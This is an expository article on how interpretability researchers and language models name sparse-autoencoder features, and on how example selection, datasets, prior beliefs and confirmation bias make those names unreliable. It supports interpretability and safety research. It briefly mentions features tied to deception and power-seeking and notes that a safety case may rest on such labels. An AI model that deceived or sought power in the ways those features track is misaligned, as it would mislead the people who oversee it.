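# How observers' expectations and culture shape the names given to neural network features

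## What a feature label is and how one is made

A feature label is a short name or description that an observer gives to one unit inside an artificial neural network. Two well-known examples are "Golden Gate Bridge" and "code error". Labels come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The units form during training rather than being designed by hand, and an observer names them afterwards, usually after reading a handful of the texts to which the unit responds most strongly. The observer may be a person or a language model (a network, such as Claude or GPT-4, that reads and writes text). The name therefore depends not only on the unit but also on the examples the observer happened to see, the words and concepts the observer had ready, what the observer expected to find, and the culture those words come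 from. Researchers have studied some of these influences directly in network features, but for others, especially culture, most of the evidence comes from people naming other things.

Labels matter because people reason from them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. It also cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features. A safety argument, a structured case that a system is safe enough for a given use, may take a label like "deception" as a premise, in which case a wrong label introduces an error into the argument.

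### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. At each layer, each token has a long list of numbers, which the model uses to compute the numbers for the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation is the number at that position for a given token in a given context, and a high number means a strong response.

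Many individual neurons are hard to label with a short name because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of many neurons. Each combination is called a direction, and it consists of the neurons in fixed proportions.

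Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list of activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction present. Training applies two penalties, one for failing to reproduce x and one for the total size of the f values. The second pushes most of the f values to zero. Neither penalty depends on meaning, and the question of whether a direction corresponds to something a person could name comes up only after training.

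A "feature" here is a neuron, or a direction found by an SAE, that responds to some inputs and not to others. Its activation is the neuron's value or, for an SAE direction, the matching f(x). The biggest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, although some 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to about 35% of it lay outside any feature that could be labeled.

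### From activations to a label

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record each feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used ten million tokens of text.
2. For each feature, sort the passages by activation. The passages at the head of the list are its top-activating examples.
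3. Show the labeller some of them, typically 10 to 20, with the active tokens highlighted. Templeton and colleagues picked their displays from the top 20 and coloured each token by the strength of the response.
4. The labeller looks for what the passages have in common and writes a short description.
5. Store the description, next to the examples, where other people can find it.

Labelling methods differ between laboratories. Paulo and colleagues gave their labeller, a language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, drawn from the whole range of activation strengths as well as from the top. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not, with an instruction to look at the words before the highlighted ones too. Paulo and colleagues asked for a concise interpretation and forbade lists of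 possible ones. A labeller that finds three plausible readings must therefore pick one, and the label omits the other two.

The best-known public collection is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions from dozens of models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide, a feature's page shows the text examples that activate it most strongly and, for many features, an explanation from a language model. Users can vote on the explanation, add their own, or enter new text to see whether the feature responds. This live test is useful because the top examples can mislead, as *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the platform's launch post, warns. Typical entries are more mundane than the famous ones. For example, a random sample in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) includes "references to specific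 tech products and their features".

Researchers, paid crowd workers and language models all label features. A researcher knows the model and usually has a hypothesis about it. A crowd worker, hired online for short tasks, typically has only the examples and a page of instructions. A language model receives the same material as text and costs very little to use. Paulo and colleagues put the price at $200 per million features. Largely because of this low cost, language models now do most of the labelling. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 16 studies that describe parts of language models, and in 14 of them a language model wrote the descriptions. People still often rate existing labels. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, had people grade labels against passages on a four-point scale, from unrelated to an accurate description.

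### One feature, several names

Feature 31164353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE shows how much choice the last step leaves the labeller. Five of its top-activating passages mention a huge park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, a time when the bridge was under constant guard, another structure that people compare to it because of its colour, a traveller hurrying to see it before sunset, and dialogue in which the bridge stands above a fort. The researchers called the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". At least three labels fit all five passages equally well, and only inputs that the labeller has not seen would distinguish them.

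| Candidate label | What it predicts for new inputs |
|---|---|
| The English words "Golden Gate Bridge" | No response to photographs or to other languages |
| The Golden Gate Bridge | A response to photographs of it, none to other bridges |
| Famous landmarks, this bridge above all | A response to photographs of it, and a weaker one to other landmarks |

Further checks show that the first label is too narrow. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, and it responds strongly to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. The choice between the other two labels depends on how much of the feature's range of activations the label has to cover. The feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

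*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review on a discussion forum, argued that the official label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature holds only at very high activations. These make up less than 10% of the cases in which the feature is active at all, an estimate made by eye from a published graph. On the review's account, the bridge is irrelevant to the median text that activates the feature. A commenter replied that strong activations also affect the model's output more, so counting every case equally overstates the problem. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how the label is used. Someone who wants to turn a feature up needs a label that is correct at the top of its range, but an alarm that goes off whenever a "code error" feature is active needs one that is correct across the whole range, or at least above a stated threshold.

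A label is a hypothesis about every input the model could receive, based on a few dozen of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, makes this point and adds that researchers have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. It also notes that interpreting top examples relies on the reader's prior beliefs about which concepts are plausible.

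The gap between fitting the examples and fitting the feature can be measured. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues obtained two labels. The narrower, written from the top examples, was about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. The broader, written from a sample of the whole range, added zones, cushions and colloquial words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". A language model then used each label to guess which new passages would activate the feature, a task on which coin-flipping scores about 0.5. The narrow label reached 0.74 and the broad one 0.93. Nothing in the top examples would have warned the labeller about Buffy. (Broader is not always better: for another feature, one about food, the label from the top examples won easily, so the choice of examples cuts both ways.)

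### What activates a feature and what the feature does

The procedure above gives evidence only about which texts activate the feature. A label can also describe how the feature, when active, changes what the model does. To get evidence for that, researchers use steering. They raise or lower the feature's activation by hand and see how the model's text changes.

The bridge feature activates on mentions of the bridge, and when Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this match between what activates a feature and what it makes the model produce is not the normal case. They took 100 random features from every layer of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's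 direction points to most directly in the model's output vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. The output score measures how much steering the feature raises the probability that the model produces those 20 tokens.

High values on both scores rarely occurred together. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero; in the last third the pattern reversed; in between, both were low. Two features make the difference concrete:

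- One in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" in its various spellings (input score 0.82). Moderate steering produced no useful effect. Strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary".
- One in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its 20 tokens include several forms of "hair", and with suitable steering the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

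The label "hair" describes the layer-22 feature's effect on output well, but it is wrong about which words activate the feature most strongly. A labeller who saw only the top-activating examples would probably, and reasonably, have chosen a different label. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

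Some directories now combine the two kinds of evidence. One labelling method on Neuronpedia shows the labeller the text around each peak activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The labeller has more evidence, but the resulting phrase may not make clear whether it describes the text that activates the feature or the feature's effect on the output. That effect may also have no single description. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts, compared the changes in the model's predictions, and found that few features had one consistent effect.

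### Agreement and validity

Agreement is the degree to which independent labellers or raters give the same answer. Validity is how accurately a label describes what the feature responds to or does. If two labellers give a feature incompatible names, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement limits how many labels can be valid. But agreement doesn't guarantee validity, because labellers who read the same passages can all make the same mistake.

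Suppose three people label a feature by reading the twenty passages that activate it most strongly. In every passage, someone working through a mathematics problem stops and corrects an earlier step, so all three write "reasoning". Then a tester inserts the word "wait" into a cake recipe, and the feature responds just as strongly. The three labellers had agreed on a wrong label. The feature detects the word "wait", which people often use when they reason. A fourth labeller would not have helped, because they would have read the same twenty passages.

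The three labellers are invented, but features like this are common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that respond far more to reasoning text than to other text, the same method several earlier studies had used to identify "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself. The criteria are strict, and a feature that fails them may still be useful for detecting reasoning in ordinary text, where those tokens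 and reasoning occur together.

Ma and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model of the SAE to give a reason to expect such features. In the model, a recurring word like "wait" takes up a single direction. Reasoning varies from one passage to the next, so its contribution is spread over many directions, and the penalty that keeps activations sparse removes small contributions first. The remaining feature responds to the cue word, but every top example also contains the surrounding reasoning, which a reader is inclined to name the feature after.

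## How the choice of examples shapes the label

Three labellers named a feature "reasoning" after seeing only the twenty passages in one body of text that activated it most strongly. They could not have known that it also responded to a cake recipe, which was not among those passages. Researchers have a good reason to show the strongest responses, which are unlikely to be noise. But a feature can be active on thousands of other passages, and its label has to hold for those too.

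### What the strongest examples leave out

Weak activations can follow a different pattern from strong ones, as with the "buffer" feature that also responds to the name Buffy. Paulo and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 500 features, using passages from every tenth of the activation range. Labels written from top examples were better than other labels for ruling out passages where the feature is inactive, but they missed more of the passages where it is active, especially at the weak end. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that its labels scored significantly lower on random fragments of text than on a mix that included the top ones. A researcher who both writes and tests labels using top examples will not notice the problem.

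A label can also be too broad, so that some inputs fit it but do not activate the feature. No list of activating passages can contain such an input. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature whose label implies that it should respond to the word "coffee" on its own, but it responds only when the right words surround it. Another feature responds to "Africa" in connection with coffee but not zebras.

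*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes one way a feature can develop gaps. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". When the specific feature is active, the general one adds no information, so the penalty on total activation favours an SAE in which the general feature stays off for "short". The result may be a "starts with S" feature that responds to 95% of the words it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. Its top examples would all start with S and would not reveal the exceptions.

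Current practice handles weak activations better than it handles passages where the feature is inactive. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), a language model still writes each label from only the top-activating passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses the ten strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the activation range. Both papers then test the label on active and inactive passages, and the November tests include hard inactive passages, on which a similar feature is active. But in both papers, the labeller sees no inactive passages before writing the label.

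### Different datasets, different meanings

The best-known demonstration that examples can mislead comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues took four bodies of text and collected from each the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. Annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of sentences. If a neuron encoded one simple concept, the same pattern should have appeared in all four sets. Instead, neuron 221 appeared to have three different meanings, depending on which text the sentences came from. The same illusion arose for directions. A clear pattern in the top sentences therefore did not prove that a neuron or direction encoded one simple concept.

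Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to two causes. First, sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's internal space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Second, every common dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so a different cluster of similar sentences lies farthest along the same direction in each dataset. Each label is accurate for its own dataset, and the labeller has no sign that another dataset would have produced a different name.

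SAEs were meant to find cleaner units than neurons, and later work gives mixed evidence on how much their labels depend on the dataset. Paulo and colleagues labelled features from two large text collections and scored the labels with the same guessing test used for the two "buffer" labels. The median score on this test, known as the detection score, was 0.74 with one collection and 0.76 with the other. The choice of collection had a larger effect on which features had any examples to show. In a sample of ten million tokens from a web collection, 15% of the features in one large SAE never became active, compared with 1% in a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

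Scores for individual features are much less stable than the averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) followed about 250 features at a time in each of two language models while changing one part of the labelling and testing procedure. They computed a reliability coefficient, which is near 1 if the same features score well every time and near 0 if a feature's score on one occasion doesn't predict its score on the next. For detection scores, changing the text collection gave a coefficient of 0.15 in one model and 0.41 in the other. Drawing a new random set of activating examples from the same collection gave 0.18 and 0.07, while rewording the label gave 0.82 and 0.93. A feature's score therefore depended far more on which passages were selected than on how the label was worded.

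Some of this dependence on the dataset may be real, since a feature for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so specialisation is an unlikely explanation there. The samples were small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and larger ones would probably give steadier scores. Unlike in the BERT result, labels from different conditions stayed close in meaning when van der Ben and colleagues measured their similarity. This suggests that SAE features rarely change their apparent meaning as drastically as neuron 221 did, but the evidence is weak because two short descriptions can be close in meaning and still lead to different predictions about an unusual input.

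In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons in language models are more interpretable than researchers had assumed, partly because automatic labels predict their behaviour well. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents this conclusion was based on, and listed kinds of text worth testing, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. This seems the right question, because people want labels partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and a sample of ordinary text contains few of those.

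### Attributes that occur together

Suppose every top image for a feature shows a dog on a sunny beach. The feature may respond to dogs, beaches, sunlight or some combination. A picture of an empty sunny beach would help the labeller decide, but more images of dogs on sunny beaches would not. The dog is irrelevant if the feature stays just as active on the empty beach, and it matters if the feature stops responding. A photograph of a kitchen at night would be nearly useless because it lacks all three attributes at once.

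A negative example is an input that does not activate the feature. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing negative examples for features of vision models. The datasets were computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue from cancer research, and satellite images. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also process images, wrote the labels. It then used each label to predict which new images activated the feature. The table gives the scores for these predictions, where random answers score about 50 and perfect answers score 100.

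| Negatives shown to the labeller | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (two methods) | 58.6 and 59.7 | 64.1 and 63.4 | 61.7 and 61.8 |
| Generated counterparts | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated counterparts come closest to giving pairs of pictures that differ only in the attribute the feature responds to. The researchers took the vision model's internal representation of an image, shifted it both ways along the feature's direction, and used an image generator to turn both versions into pictures. This worked best for faces, where a generator can add or remove many of the attributes, such as glasses and hats. For tissue and satellite images, it did worse than showing no negative examples. Concepts in those images tend to fill the whole picture, and it's hard to say what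 the counterpart of one like "open water" would be.

The advantage for faces also depends on which model writes the labels. When Qwen3-VL, a smaller model with public weights, wrote them, random negatives scored 66.9 and generated ones 64.7. Random negatives are the safer choice overall. They clearly helped on faces and satellite images, but their gain on tissue was too small to distinguish from noise. They probably help by showing the labeller what the whole dataset has in common, so that it doesn't name a feature "a human face" when every image is a face.

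The poor result for similar real images is the most relevant one to the dog on the beach. Meissen and colleagues attribute the result to the scarcity of real images that differ from a top example only in the relevant attribute. If dogs, beaches and sunlight nearly always occur together in a dataset, searching it harder will not separate them, so someone has to create an image that does. This is easier with text, since inserting "wait" into a recipe takes a second and changes almost nothing else.

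Even the best scores in the table leave a lot unexplained, but the labelling procedure is probably not the main reason. When the researchers used directions trained to detect known attributes of the faces, such as those recorded when the images were made, the generated labels scored 85.2 with random negatives and 87.5 with generated ones, compared with 88.2 for the attributes' true names. The labeller can evidently find the right name when one exists, so many SAE features may not match any short description well.

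### How the examples are displayed

Someone also has to decide how many examples to show, how much text to put around each peak and which words to highlight. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a typical current format, with up to 12 top examples and up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. It marks the peak and any neighbouring tokens that reach at least 60% of the peak's activation, so a token at 59% looks the same to the labeller as one at zero.

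For text, the measured effects of most display choices are small. These are median detection scores from Paulo and colleagues:

| Choice | Options compared | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | 10 / 20 / 40 / 60 | 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Source of passages | Top only / random active passages / spread over the range | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Activation values printed beside the passage | No / yes | 0.73 / 0.74 |

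Scores vary far more between features than between these ways of choosing examples. With passages spread over the range, the middle half of the features scored from 0.64 to 0.85. However, labels from top examples did best on a test that matches labels to passages by similarity of meaning, scoring 0.70 against 0.68 and 0.66 for the others. Small differences in the median can also hide large differences in single features, as the "buffer" and "food" labels showed.

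Slightly changing the length of the passages made no significant difference either. This is weak evidence about features that depend on information far back in a document, such as whether the text is a legal contract. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to miss such features, but left those features for later work because longer passages would mean showing fewer examples or paying for a stronger labeller.

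Display choices matter more for images. In the study by Meissen and colleagues, going from one positive example to 24 raised the score from 48.2 to 60.9 for faces and by four to six points for tissue and satellite images. Most of the gain came from the first four to eight images. For faces, putting the positives in one grid and the negatives in another scored about four points higher than showing the images separately, but for tissue and satellite images it scored about two points lower.

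The best activation range also varied with the type of image. For faces, labels were best when the positives came from the top fifth of the range. For tissue and satellite images, samples from roughly the upper half worked better, and showing only the most extreme images lowered scores by about six points. For example, a feature for pale, weakly stained tissue may respond most strongly to empty slides because they are even paler, so a labeller who sees only the strongest activations would describe blank glass instead of tissue.

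### Plausible labels from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sensible-looking label is evidence that a network has learned the concept it names. They did this by labelling features of networks whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were wholly or mostly random. They started with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the parameters with random ones of the same mean and variance. A second version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A third was the model before its first training step. They trained SAEs on all of these and on the normal model, then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and test the labels.

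The labels from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one in many settings, and in the largest model the curves overlap. The gap was wider in small models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores differed between trained and random networks with a single layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the test does not always give high scores.

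The likely explanation is that a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find features that respond to one particular word, and such features are easy to label and easy to predict. Compare two features from the random networks:

- One had "small" as the active word in all three of its strongest examples. Its label was about adjectives describing size.
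- Another responded to "Stark", in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Its label began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

The "Stark" label is bad, but the "small" label is more troubling because it would pass many tests. Although it helps predict when the feature is active, it implies that the feature responds to size as a category, when the evidence is equally consistent with a response to a single word. Anyone who read the label in a directory, without knowing where it came from, would have no reason to doubt it.

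Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words but still had labels that predicted their activation well. In random networks, features with a wide spread generally had poor labels. SAEs therefore find more abstract features in trained networks than in random ones, although the average score does not show this difference.

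Later work supports this reading. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with Heap's, measured how many of the features going into a part of the network affect each feature coming out. The connections were always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones. A labeller who reads only top examples does not see these connections.

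In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and forced the SAE's directions to stay close to random starting points. Labels for the resulting features had a mean accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE, and included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. A stricter version randomly fixed which inputs each feature responds to, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. Some fitting to the data does seem necessary, because when Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of an untrained SAE, the median detection score was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

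## How prior beliefs and vocabulary turn examples into a name

The "small" feature from a random network got a label about adjectives describing size, though the single word "small" fitted the passages just as well. The passages alone can't explain that choice, so the labeller must also have thought a feature was more likely to respond to a category of words than to a single word.

A labeller's prior is how plausible the labeller finds a concept before seeing any examples. Psychologists have studied for decades how people combine a prior with a handful of examples. Their experiments used numbers, toys and pictures, so the results bear on network features only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because participants also had to guess a general concept from a few examples of it.

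### Weighing two labels that both fit

Suppose a labeller is choosing between a narrow label and a broad one, and both fit all n examples. If the examples are random draws from the true concept, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence) gives:

odds for the narrow label after the examples = odds before × (size of broad concept ÷ size of narrow concept)ⁿ

The size of a concept is the number of inputs it covers. Each member of a concept with 200 members has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing as an example, compared with 1 in 800 for a concept with 800 members. An example that fits both concepts is therefore four times as probable under the narrower one, and this advantage multiplies with every further example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*.

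Suppose the label "red lantern" fits 200 images in a set and "round red object" fits 800, including all the lanterns. Every example so far shows a red lantern, and each one favours the narrow label by a factor of 4. Labeller A initially thinks the narrow label is ten times less likely than the broad one. Labeller B thinks it is 10,000 times less likely, perhaps because B expects features to respond to shapes and colours rather than particular objects.

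| Examples | Factor in favour of "red lantern" | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10:1 against | 10,000:1 against |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6:1 for | 625:1 against |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102:1 for | 10:1 against |
| 7 | 16,384 | 1,638:1 for | 1.6:1 for |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 105,000:1 for | 105:1 for |

After five examples, the two labellers give the feature different names, though neither has reasoned badly. After ten, they agree. Labellers usually see ten to twenty examples, so one might expect differences in their priors to have little effect on the names they choose.

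The examples outweigh prior beliefs when the competing concepts differ a lot in size. If the broad label covered 220 images instead of 800, each example would favour the narrow label by a factor of only 1.1, and twenty examples would favour it by a factor of about 6.7. That isn't enough to make even Labeller A prefer the narrow label.

When two labels cover exactly the same images, the factor is 1 however many examples the labeller sees. For example, if every picture of a New Year celebration in a dataset includes a red lantern, and red lanterns appear in no other pictures, then "red lantern" and "New Year celebration" fit equally well. Only the labeller's prior can favour one over the other, and culture is one obvious source of that prior. Similarly, in a collection of worked mathematics, the word "wait" and the reasoning around it may always appear together.

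### The number game

Tenenbaum tested whether people follow the size principle by having eight of them play a game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and rates how likely the program is to accept each of 30 other numbers.

When players saw only the number 16, they gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. A single example fits many concepts. Given only the number 16, the Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online demonstration of Tenenbaum's model, assigns a probability of 33% to powers of four, 16% to powers of two, 10% to square numbers and 2% to even numbers. These probabilities depend only on the sizes of the concepts, and smaller concepts get higher probabilities. The range contains three powers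 of four, six powers of two, ten squares and 50 even numbers.

After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, players rated powers of two near the top of the scale and all other numbers near the bottom, even though "even numbers" also fits all four examples. The size principle explains their confidence, because these examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely to be drawn at random from the six powers of two as from the 50 even numbers.

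The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple rule, and players' ratings fell gradually for numbers further from these examples. Players thought a number was more likely to be outside the set than in it once it was more than two or three below 16 or above 23. The best candidates for the set are ranges, such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24. These have eight and ten members, so four examples favour the smaller range by a factor of only about 2.4. No range is clearly the best, and the players' ratings look like an average over many of them.

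Tenenbaum's full model, which averages over 5,083 candidate concepts, accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that used only the smallest concept that fit the examples accounted for 47%. This last version did well on examples like the powers of two, where one concept dominates, but generalized too narrowly from others.

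A feature label has the same weakness as the third version, because it keeps one concept and drops the others. A later reader can't tell whether the label's author was certain of it or thought it 55% likely to be right.

The game is limited evidence for a broad theory, because only eight people played and Tenenbaum chose the candidate concepts and tuned two settings of the prior. The good fit shows that people in general behave roughly as if they followed the rule, but it doesn't measure what any one person found plausible beforehand.

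Prior beliefs strongly affect which rules people consider. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit "powers of two", but they also fit "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which Tenenbaum mentions as logically possible but psychologically implausible. The second rule covers only four numbers, so by the size principle the examples are about 5 times more likely under it than under "powers of two". No player seems to have considered it, because it sounds absurd.

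Ignoring rules with arbitrary exceptions is sensible in a number game, but less so with features, because nothing in the training of an SAE favours concepts that sound natural to people. The "starts with S" feature that misses an arbitrary 5% of S-words follows such a rule. Twenty examples would favour the correct description, gaps included, over "starts with S" by less than 3 to 1. No labeller would start out thinking one particular list of gaps even a third as likely as "starts with S", so labellers would always choose the simpler, slightly wrong label.

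The number of examples people need also depends on how much the candidate concepts overlap. Tenenbaum reports a related task in which the concepts were rectangles, each representing a range on two scales. People needed around 50 examples to settle on the tightest fit because many rectangles of nearly the same size were consistent with the examples. Features that respond to a matter of degree, such as how formal a text is or how pale a stain is, probably pose the same problem, and a typical display of 10 to 20 examples would not be enough to establish their limits.

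### Why top-activating examples break the rule

Tenenbaum's players saw random members of the concept. Top-activating examples come from one end of a ranking, and that undermines the calculation.

Suppose the feature responds to all 800 round red objects, but most strongly to the 200 lanterns because they glow. The five strongest images are then certain to be lanterns, as they would be if the feature responded only to lanterns, so they should not change the labeller's odds between the two labels. A labeller who applies the size principle will nevertheless think that five lanterns in a row would be a 1 in 1,024 coincidence if the feature responded to round red objects in general, and will conclude that it responds only to lanterns. A longer list makes the error larger, because twenty lanterns appear to favour the narrow label by about a trillion to one but still provide no evidence for it.

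The five lanterns show that the feature responds most strongly to lanterns, but not what else it responds to. A labeller who saw five images drawn at random from everything that activates the feature would almost certainly find a tomato or a balloon among them.

The error tends to make labels too narrow, which is consistent with Paulo and colleagues' finding that labels from top examples missed many of the weaker activations. Labellers don't follow the size principle mechanically, though, as the "small" feature shows. If "small" accounts for a tenth of all uses of size adjectives, three examples of it favour the single word over the broad category by a factor of 1,000, yet the labeller chose the broad category. Either it had a very strong prior against single-word features or it wasn't weighing the examples in this way. A labeller's prior can therefore cancel or even reverse the bias from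 top examples, and nobody can tell which happened from the label alone.

The calculation makes two other assumptions that fit features badly. It assumes that every example is independent, but five passages copied from the same news story are closer to one example than to five. It also assumes that membership is all-or-nothing, but the right label for a feature can depend on the activation threshold, as it does for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

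### Tests that cannot fail

A labeller who doubts a label can try new inputs. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, reported a well-known experiment on which inputs people choose to try. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason told them whether each set obeyed it. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident.

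The rule was "numbers in increasing order". Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set got a "yes", because numbers that increase by two are also in increasing order.

Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Nine of the 22 later announced at least one more wrong rule. The 22 had tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing their first rule, compared with 8 for the six who were right first time. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason the student had given for the first set reappeared as all or part of the rule. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they tried still fitted it.

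For many years psychologists cited results like these as proof of a confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave a more forgiving account. On their view, people follow a positive test strategy, meaning that they mostly check cases they expect to have the property in question. Whether this works depends on how the guess relates to the truth, which the person doesn't know. The same goes for a feature label:

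| The feature responds to | The label | Try an input that fits the label | Try an input that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round red objects | "Red lantern" (too narrow) | Always activates the feature, so the error stays hidden | A tomato activates it and exposes the error |
| Red lanterns | "Round red object" (too broad) | A tomato fails to activate it and exposes the error | Never activates the feature, so the error stays hidden |
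| Lanterns of any colour | "Round red object" (partly overlapping) | A tomato exposes the error | A green lantern exposes the error |

Wason's task falls in the first row, where positive tests are useless. Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests are often more useful in real problems. Suppose the property is rare and the guess covers about as many cases as the property does. If p is the share of all cases that have the property, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as a negative test. For example, suppose a feature is active on 1% of passages, and its label also describes 1% of passages but is wrong about three in ten of them. A passage that fits the label has a 30% chance of exposing the error, while a random passage that doesn't fit has a 0.3% chance.

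SAE features easily meet the first condition. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, an average feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000. It is doubtful that they meet the second. If labels based on top examples are often too narrow, labelers are in the same position as Wason's participants, and writing new sentences that fit a label will reassure them without testing the label much.

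Klayman and Ha also analysed a second kind of positive test, in which a person starts from cases known to have the property and checks whether they fit the guess. A doctor might take patients with a confirmed diagnosis and check whether they all have the supposed risk factors. Under the same two conditions, this is a better way to discover that a guess is too narrow than testing cases outside it. To test a feature's label this way, a labeller would draw passages from everything that activates the feature, including weak activations, and check them against the label. The top examples are also known cases, but they can't be used for this test because the labeller wrote the label to fit them.

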